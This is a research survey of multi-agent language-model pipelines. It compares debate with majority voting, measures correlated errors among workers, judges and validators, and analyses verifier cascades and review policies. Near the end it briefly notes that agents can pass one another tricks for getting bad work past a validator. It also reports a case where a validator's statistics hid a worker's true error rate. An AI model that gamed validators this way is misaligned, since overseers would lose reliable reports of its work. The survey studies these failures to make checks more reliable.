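In a vote, an agent with a sound argument counts no more than one that guessed. Debate is meant to use the arguments as well. Du and colleagues introduced the standard form in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). The agents read each other's responses and revise their own for a fixed number of rounds, and then a majority vote on their final answers decides the result.

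Such a debate differs from a single answer because several agents take part, each can revise its answer, and each reads what the others wrote. An experiment has to hold the numbers of agents and revisions constant to test whether reading what the others wrote helps.

Choi and colleagues compared nine kinds of debate among agents with a simple vote on the agents' first answers, to separate the effect of voting from that of debate. The agents were five copies of a model, and they took seven tests of arithmetic, medicine, logic, common sense and other skills.

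| Average accuracy | One agent | Best of nine debates | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting came out ahead even though the comparison favoured debate, because the best of nine debates was chosen after seeing the results and a debate makes at least three times as many model calls as the vote. For Qwen, voting's whole lead came from the arithmetic test, on which the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Across the other six tests, the two were practically equal, at 73.2% for voting and 73.4% for debate. The results support the claim that voting accounts for most of the gain, but not that debate is generally worse.

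Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. In their model, an agent's belief consists of points spread over the possible answers, and the agent gives each answer with a probability equal to its share of the points. After each round, the agent adds a point to an answer for each time it has read that answer. Suppose every agent has six of its ten points on the right answer. Each agent answers correctly 60% of the time, so three out of five answers are right on average. After reading five answers, an agent has an average of nine of its 15 points on the right answer, which is still 60%. In this kind of process, called a martingale, individual debates drift towards the right or the wrong answer, but the average share of points on the right answer stays the same.

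Choi and colleagues' conclusion depends on the assumption that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them. If sound arguments persuade agents more often than flawed ones, agents will tend to move towards the correct answer, and debate can be more accurate than a vote. Choi and colleagues relied on this effect when they changed the debate so that correct answers had more influence than wrong ones, and its results improved.

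The best evidence that debate can improve on a vote alone comes from logic puzzles. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave agents puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie or may do either. The agents had to work out each character's type, debating one character at a time. On puzzles with four characters, they solved 17% by voting on their initial answers and 69% by voting after the debate. With eight characters, the share rose from 3% to 36%.

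Voting alone can't explain gains this large. But the agents could also reconsider each character in turn, and Wu and colleagues report no control in which agents did this without debating. Such a control matters because solutions to these puzzles are easy to check, and Stav and colleagues saw large gains from revision alone on a similar logic task. A separate supervisor model also settled ties in the debates.

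More capable agents seem to judge the arguments more than weaker ones do. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that started in a wrong majority ended the round with the right answer 34% of the time, and GPT-5 mini agents did so 30% of the time. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 4% of the time in one of the teams. Agents that started in a correct majority almost always stayed there.

### Reading peers compared with revising alone

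Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) supply the missing control in *The Cost of Consensus*. They ran ten copies of a small model for three rounds under three conditions. In the debate, each agent read the answers and reasons of the other nine. In the self-correction control, each agent revised its answer without seeing the others'. In the noise control, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text has an effect regardless of its content. Every condition ended with a vote among the ten agents.

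| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone | Text used by debate, relative to revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 3.4 times |
| Maths, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 2.2 times |
| Maths, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 3.3 times |
| Academic questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 2.8 times |
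| Academic questions, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 2.2 times |
| Academic questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 2.7 times |

Debate never beat revising alone. The differences for Llama could be due to chance, but for the other two models, debate did significantly worse than the better of the two controls on both tests. Qwen's maths score more than doubled without any discussion, so comparing debate with a single answer would have made it look very successful.

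On the academic questions, 90% of the Qwen agents agreed with one another after debating, compared with 82% after revising alone, but the debating team was less accurate. On the maths problems, debate reduced agreement among the Ministral agents, and those with a correct answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses.

The experiment may underestimate the benefit of debate. To keep prompts short, Bertalanič and Fortuna cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens, which could remove the step that would have persuaded the agent reading it. The noise control used reasoning about other maths problems, which might contain useful methods. The results also come from small models, with only 100 questions in five of the six rows.

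### Unanimous errors

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison that included two newer small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B. Three copies of a model either debated or reflected separately for three rounds. Debate raised accuracy over the initial vote by 1.2 percentage points for Qwen and Gemma, and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

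But all three agents also gave the same wrong answer more often after debate than after separate reflection. The share of questions where this happened was 3.1 percentage points higher for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama. An orchestrator that treats unanimity as confirmation would therefore accept more wrong answers after a debate, even where the debate had made the answers slightly better overall.

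Debating agents often settled on a new answer before working through the arguments, so the reasoning they then wrote often justified a choice they had already made. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. In 65% of the cases where a Qwen agent changed its answer during a debate, this immediate answer already matched the one it gave later. When agents changed their answers while reflecting alone, the figure was 22%.

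A peer's reasoning shifted Qwen's preference about twice as much as the bare answer did, which suggests that agents didn't simply copy answers. But persuasion mostly favoured the side that was already larger. When a group started with a 2–1 split and ended up unanimous, it adopted the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. After twelve rounds, nearly all groups that had started divided were unanimous. Their agents were right or wrong together so consistently that three agents were worth little more than one independent voter.

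Using different models doesn't prevent agents from agreeing on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B debate ten-option exam questions in eight subjects. The agents initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 questions. After three rounds of debate, they unanimously chose a wrong answer to 469 of those disputed questions, or 23.9%. The rate ranged from 12% in maths to 35% in law.

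On some of these questions, most agents were wrong from the start, so debate didn't cause all of the errors. Debate followed by a vote was the most accurate method that Wang and colleagues compared, ahead of voting alone. Debate did better here than in most tests with small, identical models, possibly because the agents were stronger and more varied. The debate also took 12 model calls per question, so extra computation could explain part of the gain.

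The same counts suggest that agreement is stronger evidence before a debate than after it. The agents agreed from the start on 2,195 questions, and 117 of those (5%) ended in a unanimous error, compared with almost a quarter of the disputed ones. Disputed questions are harder, so the gap doesn't measure how much harm debate does. But by the end, the agents were unanimous on 97% of all questions, and an orchestrator that saw only the final answers could not identify which ones had been disputed. Recording the first answers preserves that information and takes almost no extra resources.

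### Requiring evidence for each claim

Agents can agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give different explanations of how the drug works, at most one of which can be correct. A vote hides this conflict, and a debate can hide it too. When Wang and Yang had three copies of Qwen2.5 72B debate medical questions, the agents contradicted one another less afterwards, but their reasoning also became less similar.

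Their remedy is a stricter format. An agent has to support each claim with a named medical fact, mechanism or guideline. In the debate, it has to agree with, dispute or extend a specific claim by another agent, and it has to support any dispute with a fact. It may change its answer only if it sees better evidence or finds a factual error in its own reasoning.

The format did make the agents' reasoning more consistent. Its similarity after debate, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.79 to 0.91 on one set of questions and from 0.77 to 0.91 on the other. Some of this increase could come from the shared format, but removing the labels from the text reduced the measured effect on overall alignment by at most 10%. The agents also covered more of the points that medical experts considered important, recovering 5.4 of the 8.6 percentage points that ordinary debate had lost.

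Accuracy didn't improve. It was 2.4 points lower than with ordinary debate on both sets, and 6 points lower in a smaller test with Llama 3.3 70B, although none of these differences was statistically significant. The likely reason is that the agents cited facts from memory and nothing checked them, so several agents could agree perfectly on the same false fact. A pipeline that reads documents can check each figure against its source, but agreement then adds little because the check already catches the error.

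### Auditing the reasoning where agents diverge

If agents disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the point where their reasoning diverges is a good place to look for the mistake. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentAuditor, a system built on this idea. It divides each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps with similar meanings into a tree that splits wherever the agents diverge. At each split, an auditing model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the better supported branch. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on examples in which the popular branch was sometimes wrong, so that it would not just follow the majority.

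AgentAuditor was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote across four kinds of agent team and four tests. On GSM8K, it chose the right answer in 65% of cases where the majority was wrong but another agent was right. It rejected the majority's answer in only 2.7% of cases where the majority was right.

Hegde's rule for revisions, from the previous section, implies that an audit with these rates improves accuracy if the majority is wrong in more than 4% of the cases where at least one agent is right. An ordinary model judge that read the complete answers recovered only 6.7% of the correct minorities and overruled 10.4% of the correct majorities, so it would lower accuracy unless the majority was wrong in more than 61% of the cases where at least one agent is right. The audit also used 45% less text than the judge, because it read only the steps around each disagreement.

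These results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gain shrinks as the agents improve. With Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest model tested, the gain on GSM8K was between 0.4 and 0.7 points. The audit also can't help when every agent is wrong, including when they all agree.

He and colleagues took a different approach to overruling majorities. They had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions, and 686 ended in a 2–1 split. The lone agent was right in 175 of those splits, or 25.5%. Always siding with the minority would clearly be a mistake, but majority voting loses enough correct answers to make a rule for overruling it in selected cases attractive.

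Their rule is a small statistical classifier that relies mainly on how the agents behaved, such as who changed position and which side introduced new arguments. It overruled the majority 48 times and was right 39 times, which raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. GPT-4o, acting as a judge with access to the complete debates, corrected 70 wrong answers but replaced 94 correct ones with wrong ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

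The classifier's reported gain is probably somewhat too high. He and colleagues set a separate threshold for each test using the same questions they reported results on. With a single threshold for all tests, the gain fell to 1.1 points. Eight of the 22 features also came from GPT-4o, though the classifier still gained 1.4 points without them.

### Using disagreement as a warning

An orchestrator can abstain or ask a person instead of choosing between the majority and the minority, and Wang, Xie and colleagues designed their system for this purpose. Each of three agents gives a probability for every option, and the system averages them. It uses half of the questions, for which it has the right answers, to find a cut-off that would keep the right option on a shortlist 95% of the time. On a new question, every option above the cut-off goes on the shortlist. If there is only one, the pipeline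 acts on it, and if there are several, a person receives the shortlist.

This method, called split conformal prediction, can detect doubt even when all the agents choose the same answer, because they may still give some probability to another option. After the last round of debate, it flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. Wang and colleagues' validator therefore has a true acceptance rate of about 68% and a false acceptance rate of about 18%. Of all the unanimous answers, 85% were right, compared with about 96% of those the check let through, but people would have had to review the 39% that it flagged.

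A much simpler rule, flagging every question on which the top answer's average probability was below 95%, did nearly as well. It caught 79.4% of the unanimous errors but also flagged 26.8% of the right answers. The more elaborate method, however, gives the reviewer a shortlist of answers that is guaranteed to include the right one at least 95% of the time on average. The guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of the answers the pipeline acts on without review, and it holds only if the new questions resemble those used to set the cut-off.

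The results also differed widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. In law, the agents were wrong so often that the method had to keep any option with an average probability of at least 0.3% on the shortlist. It flagged 97.5% of the unanimous errors but also 95.9% of the right answers, so almost every answer would go to a lawyer for review. In maths, the agents were so accurate that the system could meet its 95% target while accepting almost every answer, and it caught only 4 of the 35 unanimous errors. A stricter target would catch more of these errors but require more reviews. Choosing that target requires enough questions with known answers to include some that confident agents unanimously get wrong.

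## What happens when the checker makes the same mistakes as the worker?

A validator that catches 90% of a worker's errors may still accept one particular error every time. If the worker often makes that error, the pipeline is much less reliable than you would expect from the 90% figure. Retries can't correct an error that the validator accepts, and adding more validators doesn't help if they accept it too.

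### One error with five possible causes

Suppose the retrieval worker in the revenue pipeline misses the annual report, so the pipeline reports growth of 10% instead of 20%. The validator might accept the wrong figure because of something it shares with the worker.

| What they share | Why the validator accepts 10% | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | Both assume that the last quarterly report covers the fourth quarter | A program with a list of required reports |
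| Similar training data | A model from another company learned the same assumption from similar text | The same program |
| The same conversation | The validator reads the worker's statement that every report has arrived, and doesn't count them | A review in a fresh session |
| The same evidence or tool | The search tool returns only quarterly reports to both | A search of another index of filings |
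| The same instructions | The orchestrator told both to use "the latest quarterly reports" | A comparison of the instructions with the analyst's question |

Fixing one cause of shared mistakes may not fix another. A validator from a different company won't catch the error if the search tool gives it the same incomplete list, and a second search won't help if both models accept three reports as enough.

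Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models accept or reject factual claims, maths solutions, programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. A majority vote among three runs of the same model was hardly better than a single run, because the runs tended to make the same errors.

Models from different companies share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions both got wrong. Two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed. Errors were also more strongly correlated among accurate models than among weaker ones, which is a concern for pipelines that use only the best models.

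The effect of a shared conversation is less clear. In Song's experiment, a review in a fresh session did better than a second review in the original session, but not clearly better than a single review there.

In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers worked separately from one specification and still made many of the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents and provides the best evidence on shared instructions. The agents ran on 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and worked from the original specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each agent wrote the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed a screening test. On a million random inputs, two or more of the 48 failed on the same input 429 times, compared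 with an expected 115 if their errors were independent. A few bugs recurred across agents and languages, and most of the errors were traced to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Voting still helped a great deal. On average, a single program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and a group of three deciding by majority failed on 131. About two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. But if the programs' errors had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once.

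Such counts aren't enough to identify the cause, because two programs may fail on the same input for unrelated reasons. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which covers 12 models and 224 problems, therefore includes a step in which people read the faults.

### Do models favour their own output?

A model judge may prefer text it wrote itself, a bias researchers call self-preference. This differs from a shared mistake, because a judge with this bias could answer the question correctly and still overrate a wrong answer written in its own style.

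*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which GPT-4 and Llama 2 had some ability to recognise their own text, and models that were better at this favoured their own text more. The preference grew when a model refined its own output, as happens in a revision loop. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling a text as the judge's own or as another's can bias the verdict in either direction. An orchestrator can avoid the bias from labels by not telling the judge who wrote the result.

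More recent evidence casts doubt on whether judges prefer their own text in particular. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines data on models' tendency to choose model-written text over human-written text, and finds no detectable extra preference for the judge's own. If models prefer model-written text in general, switching to a judge from another company won't remove the bias.

A strong model may also rate its own answers highly because they are better. Researchers can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers and counting how many wrong answers a judge accepts from each model.

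### What nine votes are worth

Correlation measures how much two agents' errors coincide. It is 0 if an error by one agent doesn't make an error by the other more likely, and 1 if they always fail on the same tasks.

Averaging n independent votes divides their variance, a measure of random variation, by n. If the votes have an average correlation of r, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times that of a single vote. The n votes therefore carry roughly as much information as

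n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent votes. Nine votes at r = 0.44 are worth 9/4.52, or about two. As n grows, the value approaches 1/r, so even an unlimited number of votes at that correlation would be worth only 2.3.

| Average correlation | Value of three votes | Value of nine votes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

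*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula from survey sampling to nine judges from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the MNLI and SNLI tests, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench the better of two responses. The last column shows the panel's estimated score if the judges had kept the same error rates but erred independently.

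| Test | Average correlation | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.2 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.4 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.5 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 2.0 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Kohli estimates that the error rate would be about 0.02% if the judges were independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made the problem slightly worse, raising the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

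Some of the sentences are ambiguous, and the "right" answer is whatever most of 100 people chose, so a judge's answer could be reasonable and still count as wrong. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of the people agreed. The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because a developer needs an answer key to find out which judge is best.

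The correlation between errors can be even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, so their three forecasts were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research, so the true gap between models and humans may be smaller. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

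A useful vote can still be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without giving them access to legal sources. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

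Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help, but that depends on which model the vote is compared with. The vote did worse than Gemini but beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was 74.6%. Correlation only partly explains why it did worse than Gemini, because the vote also counted weak models as much as strong ones. Voting can help a developer avoid relying on a bad model, unless they already know which model is best, in which case they should use that model alone.

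### When extra judges lower precision

A panel can also act as a validator that accepts a result if most of its judges do. Let Tₖ be the share of right answers that a majority of k judges accepts, and Fₖ the share of wrong answers. The precision ceiling from the retry formula depends on the ratio of these two rates, so Iyengar proves that k judges lower the ceiling compared with one judge exactly when

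Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

In words, extra judges do harm if the acceptance of wrong answers grows by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones.

Suppose half of a worker's answers are right, and each judge accepts a right answer 90% of the time. A majority of nine judges accepts a right answer 99.9% of the time. If 40% of judges accept each wrong answer, the majority accepts it 27% of the time, and going from one judge to nine raises the ceiling on accuracy (the share of accepted answers that are right) from 69% to 79%. If 60% of judges accept each wrong answer, the majority accepts it 73% of the time, and the ceiling falls from 60% to 58%.

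Iyengar tested the condition with published verdicts by eight model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a subset of MATH, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05. The share of right answers accepted rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of only 1.03. The extra verdicts did negligible harm in practice but brought no benefit, as the share of problems with a right final answer changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points.

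On the science questions in GPQA, polling the same judges helped. A majority vote of nine judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge did, and 7% more right ones. The share of questions with a right final answer rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64. So a developer can't assume a panel that works on one kind of task will work on another. The answers came from a 2024 model, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current models.

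### Questions that every model gets wrong

An orchestrator that picks one of its models' answers can't be right on a question that every model gets wrong. Chen (2026) explains in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of such questions. The limit applies to majority votes and to routers, which send each question to one model. A revision or a debate can exceed it by producing an answer that no model gave at first.

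The correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine this limit. Suppose models A, B and C answer four questions, with errors as in one of these two cases:

| Question | Models that are wrong in case 1 | Models that are wrong in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both cases, every model gets two questions wrong, every pair of models fails together on one question, and the correlation between any two models' errors is zero. Yet the limit is 100% in case 1 and 75% in case 2. A high limit doesn't guarantee a good result, because a majority vote gets one question right in case 1 and three in case 2.

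Reaching the limit requires knowing which model to trust on each question. On one mixture of tests, always choosing the right model out of 15 would have added 4.4 percentage points to the best single model's score of 92.3%. The best of Chen's four automatic routers achieved 9% of that gain, which could have been due to chance.

#### The audit of the shared failures

In June 2026, Chen reported that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%). The project's web page, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), now reports that a later audit traced all 17 to errors in the evaluation. Sixteen came from faulty grading, such as a reference answer of "864 inches²" that no response could match, and one came from a truncated answer. The corrected count is 0 of 330, which is compatible with a true rate of shared failure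 of up to about 1%.

Most of the shared failures on other tests disappeared as well. Chen had also given the models multiple-choice science questions without the options, and every model had failed on the same 10 of 79. Most of those 10 made no sense without the options. Among the 54 questions that did make sense, there were none that every model got wrong, or four under the strictest grading rule. The only other shared failure that remained was on one of 124 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and reviewers judged that question ambiguous.

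Faulty answer keys can make independent models look highly correlated. Suppose the key marks every response wrong on 5% of questions, and nine models independently miss 5% of the remaining questions. The measured correlation is then 0.49, and the formula counts the nine votes as 1.8 independent votes, although the models' real errors are unrelated.

This distortion grows as models improve, because their real errors become rarer while the mistakes in the answer keys remain. It could also explain part of the finding that accurate models share more errors. If two good models correctly answer a question whose key is wrong, their agreement is counted as a shared error.

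Anyone who measures correlation therefore needs to read the questions that every model missed. Manrique and colleagues read the five such questions in their test. One referred to a document that the models didn't have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested doctrine. Only the other two look like real shared blind spots, because the right option was "both" or "none of the above", which models tend to avoid.

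Iyengar reports that 26 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified were not solved by any of 175 agent systems, and some of those 26 may be faulty. OpenAI has audited both that benchmark and the newer SWE-Bench Pro for evaluation flaws.

Faulty answer keys don't explain all the correlation researchers have measured. Ron and colleagues compared every program with a reference program that had itself passed 82 tests, and traced the shared failures to specific bugs.

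### Several validators in a row

A pipeline can require a result to pass several validators in turn. Each validator removes a smaller share of the wrong results that reach it than the one before, because the wrong results that pass one validator tend to be hard to detect. If the validators' errors were independent, each would remove the same share.

Suppose a worker produces equal numbers of right and wrong results. Each validator accepts every right result and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. The table compares validators that make independent errors with validators that share a blind spot. Validators with the blind spot all accept the same 10% of wrong results, and each accepts any other wrong result 22% of the time.

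| Validators | Accepted results that are right, independent errors | Accepted results that are right, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Two | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Three | 97.4% | 90.1% |
| Five | 99.8% | 90.9% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90.9% |

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, gives the general limit. If p is the worker's accuracy and w is the share of wrong results that every validator accepts, the share of accepted results that are right can't exceed

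p / (p + (1 − p)w)

When validators' errors are correlated, adding validators improves reliability more slowly, even if no error passes every time. In Han's example, with a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on wrong results, 98.2% of the results that ten validators accept are right. Assuming independence would give 99.9994%, which understates the error rate by a factor of about 3,000.

Extra validators can also do harm, because each one rejects some correct results. Han considers validators that accept 67% of correct results and 30% of wrong ones on average. The share of accepted results that are correct peaks at 78.7% with five validators and falls to 62.3% with 20. By then, the remaining wrong results pass almost every check, while each further check still rejects some correct ones.

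These results come from mathematics and synthetic data. To apply them, a developer would collect wrong results from the real worker and have the validator judge each one repeatedly. Two verdicts per result are enough to estimate the correlation. Finding the limit takes many more, because a result that always passes is hard to distinguish from one that passes 97% of the time. In Han's simulation, five verdicts per result weren't enough to distinguish them, but 50 were.

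### Choosing a different validator

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts, on real models. GPT-4o mini judged solutions to grade-school maths problems by Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, without seeing the correct answers. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest, a 0.5-billion-parameter model, and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The pattern was the same when unit tests checked solutions to the HumanEval programming problems. A checker can therefore miss a larger share of a better worker's mistakes even if the two have no particular weakness in common.

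The pipeline's own statistics can hide the problem. In another experiment, Rajput and colleagues repeatedly retrained a worker on a stronger model's corrections of answers the validator had rejected. The training made the worker worse, but the error rate measured by the validator stayed at about 3% of delivered answers. The true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

Stronger validators caught more wrong answers. On difficult maths problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers from a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted only 5% to 9%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the right ones. Rejecting some right answers to catch more wrong ones is worthwhile if retries are cheap. Rajput and colleagues studied a pipeline that sends every rejected answer to an expensive model, so the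 false alarms cancelled much of the saving.

Changing the model family can help too. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families as workers and validators on nine kinds of task. The measure was how far the precision ceiling exceeded the worker's accuracy. This gap was largest when the worker and validator came from different families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Models that were better at solving the tasks were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

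One reason may be that newer models already check their work while solving a problem, which leaves little for a separate check by the same model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models but only 1% to 2% of those from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models.

Whether two models come from the same developer is only a rough guide to whether they make the same mistakes. Among Kohli's judges, pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.60). Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel's value from 2.2 votes to 1.9, partly because it had fewer judges. Kohli compared judges with one another, while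 Lu and colleagues paired workers with validators, so the two studies measured different things. To choose a validator for a particular worker, a system builder can count how many of the worker's wrong answers each candidate accepts.

### Bringing in new evidence

A validator that relies on the same flawed evidence as the worker may accept the worker's error, even if the validator is a much better model. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculated how shared flawed evidence affects a majority vote among nine simulated workers answering yes-or-no questions. Each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases all nine rely on flawed evidence and each is wrong 80% of the time. Overall, the majority is wrong in 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.0% if the evidence is never flawed.

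Now a validator's answer replaces the majority's in every case, and the validator is wrong in 2% of ordinary cases. If it has separate evidence, the overall error rate falls from 11.6% to 2%. If the flawed evidence always misleads the validator too, the overall error rate rises slightly, to 11.8%.

Tests on real models also suggest that giving a checker evidence helps more than adding more checkers. In Gurram's experiment with wrong tool arguments, a validator that replayed the correct calls detected a large rise in errors, but a panel of three model judges without the correct values barely detected it.

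### Changing the number of votes required

A panel can choose its voting rule by which mistake does more harm, rather than always using a simple majority. A panel of nine could require seven votes to accept a result if wrong acceptances are worse, or only three if wrong rejections are worse. Li and Hai tested such rules on 174,384 real votes by their 28 models. They scored each rule by its loss, which is 100 times the sum of the share of good items it rejects and a weighted share of bad items it accepts. The weight ranged from 0.25 to 4 and represents how common and how harmful wrong acceptances are compared with wrong rejections.

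| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold, assuming independent errors | 52.50 |
| Best threshold, allowing for correlation | 50.77 |

Li and Hai chose the thresholds on half of the items and measured the loss on the other half. About four fifths of the improvement came from taking the costs into account, which a developer can do without measuring any correlation. Allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the loss by only another 1.73 points.

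*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proves that combining judges' votes as if they were independent can produce the opposite of the verdict the votes best support. Its method, which models the dependence between judges, did better than standard methods on three real datasets. But no rule can recover information that the votes don't contain. In Kohli's tests, giving more weight to accurate judges, or estimating each judge's error rates from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

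### Choosing which results to check

Checks with new evidence can take a lot of resources, so an orchestrator may want to check only some results. Krishnamaneni and Kurni's simulation shows that checking close votes, the obvious policy, can be the wrong choice. They gave each policy enough checks for about a quarter of the cases, using a validator with separate evidence.

| Workers' error rate when evidence is flawed | No checks | Random checks | Close votes first | Best policy |
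|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.6% wrong | 9.1% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 11.8% wrong | 9.4% | 10.0% | 6.7% |

When flawed evidence misleads the workers more strongly, they agree unanimously on a wrong answer more often. At an error rate of 80%, 10% of unanimous answers are wrong, and the best policy is to check close votes first. At an error rate of 90%, the share of unanimous answers that are wrong rises to 24%. Checking close votes first is then worse than checking at random, and the best policy is to check unanimous answers first.

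A real orchestrator doesn't have these rates, but it can estimate them by having people check a sample of both unanimous and divided verdicts. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was wrong on 9% of unanimous verdicts and 37% of divided ones. For that panel, it would be better to validate the divided verdicts first, provided the validator is more accurate on them than the panel was.

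## How do errors and shortcuts spread from one agent to another?

Agents in a pipeline work from one another's output, so one agent's mistake can spread to the rest. Suppose the retrieval worker in the revenue pipeline records that a company's fiscal year ends in June instead of December. Every later worker may then use the wrong reports, even if each would have got the date right by itself. Agents can also pick up shortcuts from one another, such as a trick for getting bad work past a validator.

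### Where teams of agents fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists types of failure that many later papers use. Six experts read 150 run records and sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. An earlier version of the paper covered seven multi-agent frameworks and over 200 tasks. The current version covers 1,642 runs, and OpenAI's o1 model labelled most of them. On a test sample, o1 found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked.

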